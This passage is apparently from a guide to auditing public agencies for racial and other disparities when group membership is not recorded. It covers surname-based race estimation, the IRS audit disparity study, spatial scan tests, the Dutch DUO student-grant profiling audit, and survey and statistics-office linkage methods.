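Repair requests, delivery accounts and permit applications often include a name as well as an address. The name lets an auditor estimate different probabilities of group membership for neighbours, who would all get the same estimate from their address alone. This helps most with person-based policies. The name must belong to the person the policy affects. An inspection log, for example, may contain only the landlord's name, which is a poor guide to the tenants' group membership.

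### Surname geocoding

In the United States, the usual way to combine names with addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It needs two public tables: census counts of each racial group by area, and the Census Bureau's figures on how common each surname is in each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, write the probability that a person belongs to group *r* as

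P(*r* | surname, place) = P(place | *r*) × P(surname | *r*) × P(*r*) / *T*,

where *T* is the sum of the same product over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Since P(place | *r*) × P(*r*) is proportional to the group's share of the local population, the auditor can start from the area's composition. Take a neighbourhood that is 80% group A and 20% group B, and a surname that belongs to 2 in every 1,000 members of group A and 6 in every 1,000 members of group B. For a resident with that surname,

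P(group B) = (0.2 × 0.006) / (0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.002) = 43%.

The address alone would give a 20% chance. In a neighbourhood that is 80% group B, the same surname would raise the chance from 80% to 92%. These probabilities are useful for averages over many people, but they don't establish anyone's race. Their legal standing is a separate question.

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. For example, it assumes that White people named Smith are as likely as other White people to live in any given place. Broad categories can break this assumption. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Korean and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian person named Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States.

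The tables also have to describe the people in the log. If a service's customers have a different racial mix from the country as a whole, and the auditor knows that mix, the auditor should use it for P(*r*) instead of the national figure.

An extension adds first names by multiplying in P(first name | *r*). If the resident in the example has a first name that is four times as common in group B as in group A, the chance of belonging to group B rises from 43% to 75%. First names identify Black Americans better than surnames do, but the first-name frequencies come from mortgage applications instead of the census, and the formula now assumes that first name, surname and place are all independent within each race. Parents choose first names, so the names may also reflect income and education.

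### Who gets misclassified

McCartan and colleagues checked BISG against recorded race in a random sample of a million entries from North Carolina's voter file. They assigned each voter to the group with the highest probability. This was right for 76.2% of voters when they combined surnames with counties, 78.5% with census tracts and 79.6% with census blocks. These figures are less impressive given that the file is 71% White. Labelling every voter as White would be right 71% of the time, but it would leave no disparity to measure.

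More precise addresses therefore added little. Census blocks did slightly worse than tracts on a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, probably because census errors matter more in small areas.

The mistakes don't affect all groups equally. In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) compared the version with first names against tax records combined with data on race, and found that it overstated the chance that non-White people were White. When they used these probabilities to study the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, the estimated differences between White and non-White taxpayers were too small.

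Black Americans are hard to identify partly because many share surnames such as Williams and Brown with White Americans. In a study of US tax returns, only 4.4% of taxpayers had a 90% or higher chance of being Black, although about 12% of the population was Black. Only people who lived in a heavily Black neighbourhood and had a distinctive first name and surname got a probability near 100%. Black people with common names in mixed areas mostly have low probabilities, so they have little weight in an estimate of the Black rate. If an agency treats them differently from other Black people, the estimate will be wrong.

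### Why a good proxy can give a wrong disparity

An auditor can turn the probabilities into a disparity by labelling each person with the likelier group or by weighting each person's outcome by the probabilities. Both methods can fail even if the probabilities are exactly right. Imagine an area with only two surnames:

| | Residents | Members of group B | Reached by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
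| Surname 1 | 500 | 400 | 180 |
| Surname 2 | 500 | 100 | 270 |

The service reached 30% of group B and 60% of group A, regardless of surname, a gap of 30 points. Labelling everyone with surname 1 as group B and everyone with surname 2 as group A is right for 80% of residents, about the same accuracy as in North Carolina, but it gives estimated rates of 36% and 54%, a gap of 18 points. Weighting gives estimates of about 40% and 50%, a gap of 11 points.

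Weighting, like the neighbourhood estimate, fails here because members of group B fare worse than members of group A with the same surname and address. The result was similar in North Carolina, where the share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The estimated gap was 32.5 points with labelling and 24.1 with weighting. Using blocks instead of counties made the labels more accurate but barely reduced the errors in the estimated gap.

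McCartan and colleagues recommend that auditors focus more on calibration than on accuracy. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 40% of the people assigned a 40% chance of being Black are Black. Adding first names could make the labels more accurate but worsen the calibration, which would bias any estimate that uses the probabilities.

Weighting does work if the proxy includes everything that the decision depends on. A model that ranks repair requests only by address and type of damage gives the same rank to a Black and a White resident with the same address and damage. If the auditor calculates the probability of each race given both inputs, weighting will recover the true disparity in the rankings. These probabilities are hard to calculate because census tables give race by place, age and sex, but no public table gives race by type of damage. Once staff override the model, the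 auditor would also have to include whatever information they use.

### A range for racial disparities in US tax audits

An auditor can also fit a line to outcomes, using the probability of belonging to group B in place of an area's composition. In the two-surname example, the share reached falls from 54% to 36% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives the true rates, 60% and 30%. The method works in this example because surname makes no difference to outcomes within either group.

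In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used weighting and regression as the two ends of a range. They studied the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has names and addresses but doesn't collect race. Their main data cover about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from first name, surname and block group. For the 27% of returns where at least one of these was missing, they used the rest.

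The range relies on contextual reinforcement, applied to estimated probabilities instead of area shares. Here that means two conditions have to hold on average:

- Among taxpayers with the same estimated chance of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated chance of being Black at least as often as those with a lower chance.

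Both are plausible. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may be more likely to face a tax audit because of the rules on which children they can claim. Some research also finds that Black people with distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and in parts of the income range, people with lower incomes face more tax audits.

To test the conditions, Elzayn and colleagues matched tax returns to North Carolina's voter file by name and address, which gave them the race of about 2.5 million taxpayers. They sorted the taxpayers by estimated probability, compared Black and non-Black taxpayers within each group, and checked whether tax audits became more common within each race as the probability rose. Both conditions held, including after they reweighted the sample to resemble the country, and voter files from six other states gave similar results.

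Weighting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Bounds computed without the two conditions couldn't show which group had the higher rate.

The weighted gap is about 60% of the regression gap, compared with 24% in the invented town, because names and addresses together identify group membership better than the town's area shares did. Elzayn and colleagues got similar results when they used addresses alone and when they repeated the analysis for four other tax years.

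The conditions don't hold for every subgroup. Among taxpayers who don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, the researchers could not confirm the second condition in the North Carolina data, and the true gap was slightly larger than the regression estimate. Regression may also fail to give an upper limit for married couples who claim the credit jointly. The sample leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, and the researchers uniquely matched only 47% of records. Separate research also found the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments nationwide.

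The ordinary margin of error is tiny because there are so many returns. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, warn that such margins are too narrow because they treat the estimated probabilities as known. They propose a resampling method that accounts for the uncertainty in those probabilities but doesn't correct bias. A similar adjustment made the tax estimates only slightly less precise, so the two conditions matter much more here than sampling error.

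### How selection without race produced the gap

The disparity was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to this disparity among claimants, although other methods put its share as low as 32%. A computer program selected most of these returns for audit without using race, so the researchers looked for the cause in what the program was designed to find.

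Ordinary tax audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to check. The agency also audits a random sample of returns, as a city could inspect randomly chosen homes. The researchers had nearly 72,000 of these random audits. They used the credit claimants in this sample to simulate different selection rules, each auditing about 1.45% of claimants. The table uses the weighted estimates.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
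|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total unpaid tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Selecting tax returns for overclaimed credits leads to more audits of Black claimants than selecting for the most unpaid tax from any source. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, a mistake that was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest amounts of unpaid tax usually come from business owners who report so little income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these taxpayers are disproportionately non-Black. The choice of target therefore explains much of the gap in audits between Black and non-Black claimants, as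 it explained much of the gap for the health-care score that predicted costs.

Even with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be about 1.1 points instead of nearly 2. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and records for children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack information about the father.

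Changing the target would make tax audits more expensive. A return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other returns that claim the credit. If the agency audited the same number of claimants but selected them by total unpaid tax, its costs would rise nearly tenfold, though the extra tax it found would still far exceed the extra cost. In the short term, it might have to audit fewer claimants because it has limited trained staff.

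### The tax agency's response

In a 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings and did not consider race in selecting returns. That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and that it was testing two other ways of selecting claimants, one based on errors in eligibility for the credit and the other on errors in business expenses.

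TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency, reports that the responsible division opened 53% fewer audits of credit claims. The number fell from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 the next year. Fewer Black claimants therefore face an audit, but halving every claimant's risk leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. A change in the ratio would have to come from the new selection methods.

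The IRS planned to measure that change with the same name-and-address method once most of the new tax audits had closed. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity and hadn't decided how to use the results. The IRS agreed to adopt an annual process for monitoring who gets selected for audit.

Using the same method before and after a rule change makes the comparison easier, but the error in the weighted estimate may also change if the new rules affect which Black taxpayers the IRS selects. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the check against known race under the new rules.

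### Comparing surnames within the same area

Regressing outcomes on race probabilities estimated from names and addresses gives wrong results when outcomes depend on place as well as race. McCartan and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with different surnames in the same area. They assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. Their method allows race to affect the outcome, whereas weighting assumes it does not.

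For each surname in an area,

share reached = Σ (rate for group *r* in that area) × P(*r* | surname, place),

where the sum runs over the groups. The auditor knows the share reached and the probabilities, so only the group rates are unknown. In the two-surname example, this gives two equations, with *a* and *b* as the rates for groups A and B:

0.36 = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*, and 0.54 = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*.

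The solution is 60% for group A and 30% for group B. Unlike a new area, a new surname adds an equation but no unknowns, provided surnames differ in racial mix.

A real area may have only one or two people with a given surname, so solving the equations directly can give impossible rates. McCartan and colleagues therefore use a statistical model called BIRDiE, which works in repeated steps:

1. Start with each person's BISG probabilities and use them to estimate the group rates.
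2. Update each person's probabilities using the outcome. If group B rarely gets the service, someone who got it is less likely to belong to group B.
3. Estimate the group rates again with the new probabilities, and repeat until the results settle.

The model can estimate each area separately or use data from other areas to inform estimates for those with few records. On the million North Carolina voters, it ran in less than 25 seconds on a laptop. It estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, while weighting gave 24.1 and the true gap was 54.6. Regression on precinct totals from the same state had overstated the gap by about 13 points, so using names roughly halved the error. Using party registration to update the probabilities also raised the accuracy of the race labels from 79.6% to 82.9%.

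The method can also adjust for need. The auditor first estimates how need varies by race, then uses the updated probabilities to estimate outcomes by race and need. This requires the further assumption that surname is unrelated to need among people of the same race in the same place. When McCartan and colleagues estimated party registration separately for people who had and hadn't voted in 2020, the new method came close to the true figures, while weighting and labelling were off by more than 10 points for Black voters.

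### When surnames do affect the outcome

Discrimination based on names would undermine the surname method. In the two-surname example, suppose staff looked only at the surname on each request and reached 36% of people with surname 1 and 54% of people with surname 2, whatever their group. The table of totals would be the same. The true gap between groups would be 11 points, which is what weighting estimates, but the surname method would still give an estimate of 30. The auditor therefore has to find out what staff see when they decide. Removing names from requests makes the method's assumption easier to defend.

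National origin can also connect surnames with outcomes. If a city offers its website in Chinese but not Vietnamese, Asian residents with Vietnamese surnames may get worse service than their Asian neighbours with Chinese surnames. One remedy is to sort surnames into smaller ethnic groups and let outcomes differ among them. McCartan and colleagues did this with nine groups, drawing partly on the 1930 census. They found small connections between surname group and party registration, but allowing for them changed the estimated rates by only 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. This check can find only differences among the chosen groups, and the assumption can't be confirmed from the log.

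An auditor who can't model differences between places well can instead leave addresses out. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* describes a version that uses surnames alone. This version still converges on the true rates when outcomes depend on place as well as race, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. It also can't show how the disparity differs between districts.

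The surname approach can help estimate differences between groups when the true differences are unknown. McCartan and colleagues applied it to 17 million tax returns from 2019 to study the home mortgage interest deduction. They estimated that 10.6% of White taxpayers claimed it, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and about 12% of Asian taxpayers. Lower home ownership could explain the difference for Black taxpayers but not all of the difference for Hispanic taxpayers.

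### Gaps in error rates

The weighting and regression estimates can also bound gaps in error rates, such as the share of people in need whom a policy misses. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, under the same two conditions, applied only to the people in the error rate's denominator. For missed hazards, the auditor keeps only the homes with hazards, uses weighting and then regression to estimate the racial gap in the share that inspectors missed, and checks the conditions on a small sample with known race.

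The probabilities also have to be right for the people in the denominator. Suppose 20% of an area's homes belong to group B, and 40% of those homes have a hazard, compared with 20% of group A's. Group B then has a third of the homes with hazards. An auditor who used the area-wide figure of 20% would underestimate its share.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predicted who would vote in the 2016 election in six southern states. The method's ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those of earlier methods, which didn't use a sample with known race. Election records show whether each registered voter cast a ballot, so the researchers could see every error the models made. An inspection log doesn't show every error, so an auditor with good data on names still needs an independent measure of hazards.

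### Attributes that names don't reveal

Names are almost useless for an audit by disability. If a surname is equally common among disabled and non-disabled people, it cancels out of the BISG formula and leaves only the area's disability rate. If that rate averages 13% across areas, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the neighbourhood estimate would be less than 1% of the regression estimate, and the range between them would be nearly as wide as the regression estimate.

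First names are the main clue to a person's sex, because addresses and most surnames in English-speaking countries don't indicate it. A table of first names by sex can give probabilities close to 0% or 100% for names such as Mary, but close to 50% for names that both sexes use. Initials and many Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet are also ambiguous. An auditor who drops people with ambiguous names may remove more people of one national origin than of others, which may change the measured disparity.

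The US census doesn't ask about religion, so an auditor there lacks the local figures that BISG starts from. In countries where surnames are associated with religious communities, names may reveal more, but official tables of surnames by religion are uncommon. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes using lists of names associated with each group instead of a table of how often each name occurs in each group. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina, which record race, this method performed as well as ordinary BISG.

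The same paper applies the method to religious sect in Lebanon. Elsewhere, an auditor would need suitable name lists and a sample of people whose group is known, to check that the probabilities are calibrated. Local population shares can be harder to find than name lists. France's census, for example, doesn't record race, so auditors there have no official figures on an area's racial composition to combine with the names.

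## Searching for unequal treatment without naming groups

An auditor who can't infer group membership from names or addresses can still search for places or kinds of case where a policy gives unusual results. This search needs no protected attribute or proxy. It produces a list of places or clusters of cases to investigate, but the auditor needs other evidence to find out who is affected and why the results differ.

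### How a fixed grid can hide a difference

The simplest way to search is to divide the map into districts and compare them, but the result depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose four blocks in a row each have 100 repair requests, and crews finish 40%, 80%, 80% and 40% of them on time. Pairing the first two blocks and the last two gives two districts with on-time rates of 60% each. An agency that draws its own districts can therefore make its service look even, as a political party can gerrymander electoral districts.

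A model can look fair on every group defined in advance but treat smaller groups within them unequally. Kearns and colleagues (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering", as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains.

One response is to try many grids. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, calculate how much a model's performance varies between the cells of each grid, then average this variance over the grids. The average can mislead when some cells contain few outcomes. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, made two maps with 10,000 outcomes each. On the first, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive. On the second, the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The first map still got the worse score, 0.052 against 0.043, because its outcomes were unevenly spread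 and the share of positive outcomes in sparse cells varied by chance.

### The spatial scan

Sacharidis and colleagues adapted a method that public health researchers use to find clusters of diseases such as leukaemia. *Semantic Scan* (2016) describes the original version, which draws circles of many sizes around each location and looks for the circle where the number of cases differs most from the expected number. Overlapping regions of different sizes make it harder to hide a difference by moving a boundary.

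A fairness audit tests whether outcomes are independent of location, meaning that every region has the same underlying rate as the rest of the map. Because observed rates will always differ a little, the auditor compares how well a single rate everywhere fits the records with how well separate rates inside and outside a region fit them.

Let *N* be the number of cases on the map and *P* the number with a positive outcome, and let *n* and *p* be the same counts inside the region. The likelihoods of the records under the two explanations are

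L₀ = *r*^*P* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − *P*),

L₁ = *a*^*p* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *p*) × *b*^(*P* − *p*) × (1 − *b*)^(*N* − *n* − *P* + *p*),

where *r* is the overall rate, *a* the rate inside the region and *b* the rate outside. The larger L₁/L₀ is, the more unusual the region.

Suppose a city finishes 12,000 of 20,000 repairs on time, a rate of 60%. The auditor divides the map into 200 squares with 100 requests each, and in one square crews finished only 45 on time. The rate in the other squares is 60.08%, so the logarithm of the ratio is

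45 ln(0.45/0.6) + 55 ln(0.55/0.4) + 11,955 ln(0.6008/0.6) + 7,945 ln(0.3992/0.4) ≈ 4.6.

The records are about 99 times as likely with two rates as with one. This would be good evidence if the auditor had chosen the square beforehand, because chance alone would produce a departure this large, in either direction, only about 0.3% of the time. But the auditor picked the most unusual of 200 squares, and chance alone would make at least one of them look this unusual more than 40% of the time.

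The scan corrects for this by simulation:

1. Keep every case where it is, but draw its outcome at random using the citywide rate.
2. Calculate the ratio for every region and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 999.
4. Rank the largest ratio from the real map among the simulated ones. If it comes *k*th out of 1,000, the p-value is *k*/1,000.

Here the real map would rank roughly 440th, so the auditor has no good evidence that location matters. If crews had finished only 40 repairs on time in that square, the p-value would be about 0.02. The simulation also works when regions overlap, where simply multiplying probabilities would not.

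### Mortgages and crime reports

Sacharidis and colleagues tried the scan on 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America decided in 2021, of which it approved 62%. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells had significantly different approval rates at the 0.5% level. The strongest result came from northern California, where the bank approved 84% of nearly 8,000 applications. The variance method instead flagged sparse cells, such as one in Iowa with five applications, all denied. At the national denial rate, five applications would all be denied 0.8% of the time, so a few such cells are unsurprising on a grid of 5,000.

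The scan can also compare error rates if the auditor knows the true outcomes. Sacharidis and colleagues trained a model on Los Angeles crime records to tell serious incidents from less serious ones. It recognised 58% of the serious incidents citywide, but only 51% of the nearly 3,000 serious incidents in part of Hollywood.

With this many records, a scan may flag differences too small to matter, so an auditor should report the size of each difference as well as its p-value. When Sacharidis and colleagues scanned the mortgage data with 2,000 squares of various sizes, 700 were significant, and 28 remained after they removed overlaps. The test also did not adjust for applicants' income or credit history, which could explain the high approval rate in northern California.

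The auditor still has to choose which regions to try. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, point out that the 2023 study gave no rule for this and didn't measure how reliably the scan finds real unfairness. They suggest limiting the largest cells to half the population, making the smallest about the size of a city block, and repeating each grid in several shifted positions.

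Another weakness is that the simulation draws each outcome independently. Saxena and colleagues warn that nearby cases tend to resemble each other, which breaks an assumption of many standard tests. If one burst main delays 30 repairs on the same street, the simulation counts them as 30 separate delays, which makes the p-value too small. Counting linked requests as one incident would reduce this problem.

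Lettich and colleagues extend the scan to people who regularly spend time in several places. They find where each person stops, rank the grid cells by the number of different days the person stopped there, and keep the top few. They then test every combination of cells that appears in at least one person's top few. In their invented example, a lender approves 40% of the applicants who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, but 60% of everyone else.

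In thousands of simulated datasets, the method was effective at detecting unfair treatment and finding the people affected, but how precisely it located the places depended on the grid. It needs detailed movement records, which a repair log doesn't contain. Movement records can reveal a person's religion, so leaving out group labels doesn't remove the privacy problem.

### Clusters of similar cases

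Unusual treatment may be concentrated in one type of case rather than in one place. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used a clustering tool to re-examine how DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, chose which students to check for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home.

From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students mainly on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Before a further adjustment, a student aged 15 to 18 at the lowest vocational level who shared a postcode with their parents scored 144, while a university student aged 23 or 24 who lived 20 to 50 kilometres away scored 12. DUO classed anyone with 60 or more as high risk.

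The tool works in four steps:

1. Put all the cases in one cluster and choose a measure, such as the error rate or the share classed as high risk.
2. Find the cluster where the measure varies most and split it in two, grouping cases with similar characteristics.
3. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
4. Repeat with the clusters not yet tried.

DUO had reviewed only 3,179 cases by hand, too few to analyze errors across all students, so Holstege and colleagues used the share classed as high risk instead. For 2014, the tool divided 214,599 students into three clusters.

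| | Students | Typical members | Classed as high risk | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

Because the tool looks for clusters that differ, testing those clusters on the same records would exaggerate the differences. Holstege and colleagues therefore formed the clusters from 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%, using a stricter threshold because they were testing several clusters. The differences remained. In simulations without these precautions, the tool too often found bias where none existed.

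Holstege and colleagues calculated the last column of the table separately from the tool, using data from Statistics Netherlands on the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. Everyone with the same combination falls in the same cluster, so they could average these shares for each cluster without guessing which students belonged to it.

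This was an easy test for the tool. An earlier audit using the same kind of totals had already found the disparity, and in 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The tool also clustered students by the three characteristics that DUO used to score them, so its clusters largely reproduced the scoring rule. Anyone with the rule could have read it and asked the statistics office about the students it targeted. Clustering is likely to help more when a model is too complicated to read. Even then, Holstege and colleagues say, the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination unless human experts assess the context.

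### Training for an unknown worst-off group

Other methods use high error to change a model instead of auditing it. Ordinary training minimises average error, which can leave a small group with high error. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) describes two influential attempts to prevent this without group labels.

Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) considered many ways of reweighting the training data, within a set distance of the original, and minimised the average error under the worst of them. This limits the error for any sufficiently large group, whoever its members are. In practice, the method ignores errors below a cut-off and squares the amount by which each remaining error exceeds it. With a cut-off of 0.2, cases with errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 contribute 0, 0.04 and 0.36. The third case counts nine times as much as the second, although its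 error is only twice as large. A few wrongly recorded cases with large errors can therefore dominate the training.

Lahoti and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this sensitivity by adding a second model that gives more weight to regions of the data where the first model makes many mistakes. The first model must then improve in those regions to lower its weighted error. According to Kenfack and colleagues, Chakrabarti (2023) argued that this approach can miss some groups because the pattern of errors shifts during training. Chakrabarti's version gives extra weight only to regions with statistically significant error and did better in a range of tests.

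Later assessments are mixed. Kenfack and colleagues report that such methods fail to equalise selection rates, although some reduce gaps in error rates. Wang and colleagues warn that the "worst-off group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community. *Fairness Without Demographics Through Knowledge Distillation* argues that the objective can be too strict to improve fairness between groups and can greatly reduce accuracy. Researchers also evaluate these methods on data with known groups, but a city without group labels couldn't check whether the new model had helped any particular group.

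Some spatial methods also alter a model's output. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2022), in *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness*, limit how quickly a score can change with distance, so that neighbours on opposite sides of a district line get similar insurance quotes. Smoothing the scores this way doesn't measure whether the original or the new scores disadvantage a group. An agency that adopts any of these methods still needs an audit afterwards.

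Methods based on error also depend on the outcome records. In the leaking-pipes example, residents of South reported only 40 of their 100 leaks. A model that predicts 40 leaks there has no error when measured against the records, so neither a search for clusters with high error nor worst-group training would draw attention to South.

### What a flagged place means

Comparing how places are treated can show a gap even when groups are treated equally, and can miss a large gap between neighbours. Suppose two towns each have two districts of the same size, and every district is half group A and half group B.

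| | Reached in District 1 | Reached in District 2 | Group A reached | Group B reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Town 2 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

In Town 1, the service treats neighbours alike, so the difference between the districts affects both groups equally. In Town 2, the service favours group A within each district. A scan of districts would flag Town 1 but not Town 2.

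Saxena and colleagues criticise research that considers only location, partly because US law doesn't forbid decisions based on location alone. They also note that spatial fairness researchers, including Sacharidis and colleagues, have rarely tested whether addressing differences between places reduces unfairness to protected groups. A flagged district may still deserve better service, but an auditor can't argue for it under discrimination law without evidence about the people who live there.

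A flagged place may also have greater need. The version of the scan in *Semantic Scan* can allow for this, because it compares the count in each region with an expected count that the auditor supplies. Suppose a survey of building hazards implies 50 inspections in a district, and the city carries out 80. The log ratio is

80 ln(80/50) + 50 − 80 ≈ 7.6,

and the auditor again uses simulation to judge whether it is unusual. The expected count must come from a measure of need independent of the policy.

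Lettich and colleagues describe another approach, which compares pairs of places that are similar in legitimate respects but differ in a protected attribute. This reintroduces group information into the audit, and the result depends on which places the auditor regards as similar.

### When to search first

A search without groups is a sensible first step when the auditor has a large log but doesn't know which groups to compare, or when the census doesn't record the relevant attribute. It suits place-based policies best. If a utility is deciding where to make repairs first, a scan could narrow thousands of streets to a few areas where the auditor can interview residents, inspect equipment and check local needs. For police stops, where officers choose among people on the same street, a scan could miss the most important disparity, so the auditor would do better to start by finding out who was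 stopped.

If the search leads to a comparison between groups, the auditor should calculate the disparity across the whole city. The flagged areas stood out partly by chance, so using only those areas, or only the records used to find them, would tend to exaggerate the gap.

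## Obtaining true group membership for some of the people

An auditor who learns the true group of even a few thousand people can replace some of the assumptions behind the earlier methods with data. The auditor can ask people directly or have an office that already holds the information do the counting. Encryption can keep the people who run the audit from reading individual answers. All of these approaches leave some error, and the law limits most of them.

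### Surveys and labelled subsamples

The cheapest method is to add an optional question to the form or app that people use to request a service. The agency stores the answers separately from the request log, and an audit team links the two and reports only group averages. The audit team sees each respondent's group, but the staff who decide on requests don't need to.

Often, few people answer voluntary surveys about their group membership. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have filled in the company's voluntary survey on race and ethnicity. LinkedIn tried to correct for this using estimates of each member's chance of responding. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately. *Statistical Challenges in Analyzing Migrant Backgrounds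 Among University Students* (2025) compares an opt-in online survey at an Italian university with the university's full records, in which the researchers had identified students with a migrant background. The survey sample was significantly skewed.

A labelled subsample is better evidence. The auditor draws records at random from the log, then tries to find out each person's group by letter, phone or home visit. Interviewers and the audit team see the answers. Random selection avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, but refusals can still bias the sample.

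Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 people and 600 answer. The service reached 180 of the 300 respondents in group A (60%) and 150 of the 300 in group B (50%). According to the log, it also reached 220 of the 400 people who refused. This 55% rate matches the rate among respondents, but the gap between the groups could still be very different in the full sample. If the 220 all belong to group A and the other 180 refusers to group B, group A is 46 points ahead. If the reverse is true, group B is 34 points ahead. Both extremes are unlikely, and the refusers' names and addresses would help rule them out.

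### How many people a survey needs

Suppose the service reaches 50% of group A and 45% of group B. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap with a test at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560,

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. That makes about 3,120 answers in total, if the auditor can get equal numbers from each group.

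Without group labels, the auditor usually can't. If group B makes up 20% of the population and everyone has the same chance of selection, the survey needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 / 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.2] / 0.05² ≈ 4,860

answers. At a 60% response rate, the auditor has to approach about 8,100 people. At LinkedIn's 6%, it would be 81,000. Sampling more heavily in areas where group B lives reduces the number, as long as the auditor weights the answers to compensate. A 10-point gap takes only about a quarter as many answers, and a small sample may also be enough to check the sign of the gap between neighbours. None of these numbers allows for bias from refusals, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

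### Linkage by a statistics office

Some countries have a statistics office that already knows where residents and their parents were born. An agency can then get group totals without asking anyone:

1. The agency sends the office a list of the people in its log, with the decision it made about each.
2. The office matches the list to its own records in a secure environment.
3. It counts the members of each group at every stage of the process.
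4. It rounds the counts, withholds very small ones and returns the rest.

The office sees all the data but gives the agency only rounded totals. Without rounding, the agency could request totals for 50 people, then for the same 50 plus one more, and subtract to find the added person's group. Rounding doesn't prevent every disclosure. If the office reports that all 20 people in a category belong to one group, the agency learns each person's group.

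The Dutch agency DUO used this method to examine its checks on grants for students living away from home. Earlier evidence was weaker. It rested on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC also compared migration statistics by postcode, but concluded only that it could not say with full certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally.

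In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for 1,401 groups of students, covering more than 300,000 people over five years. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, follows the students who had the grant in February 2014 through each stage. A student counts as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

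| Stage, 2014 | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Classed as high risk by the scoring rule | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check by staff | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

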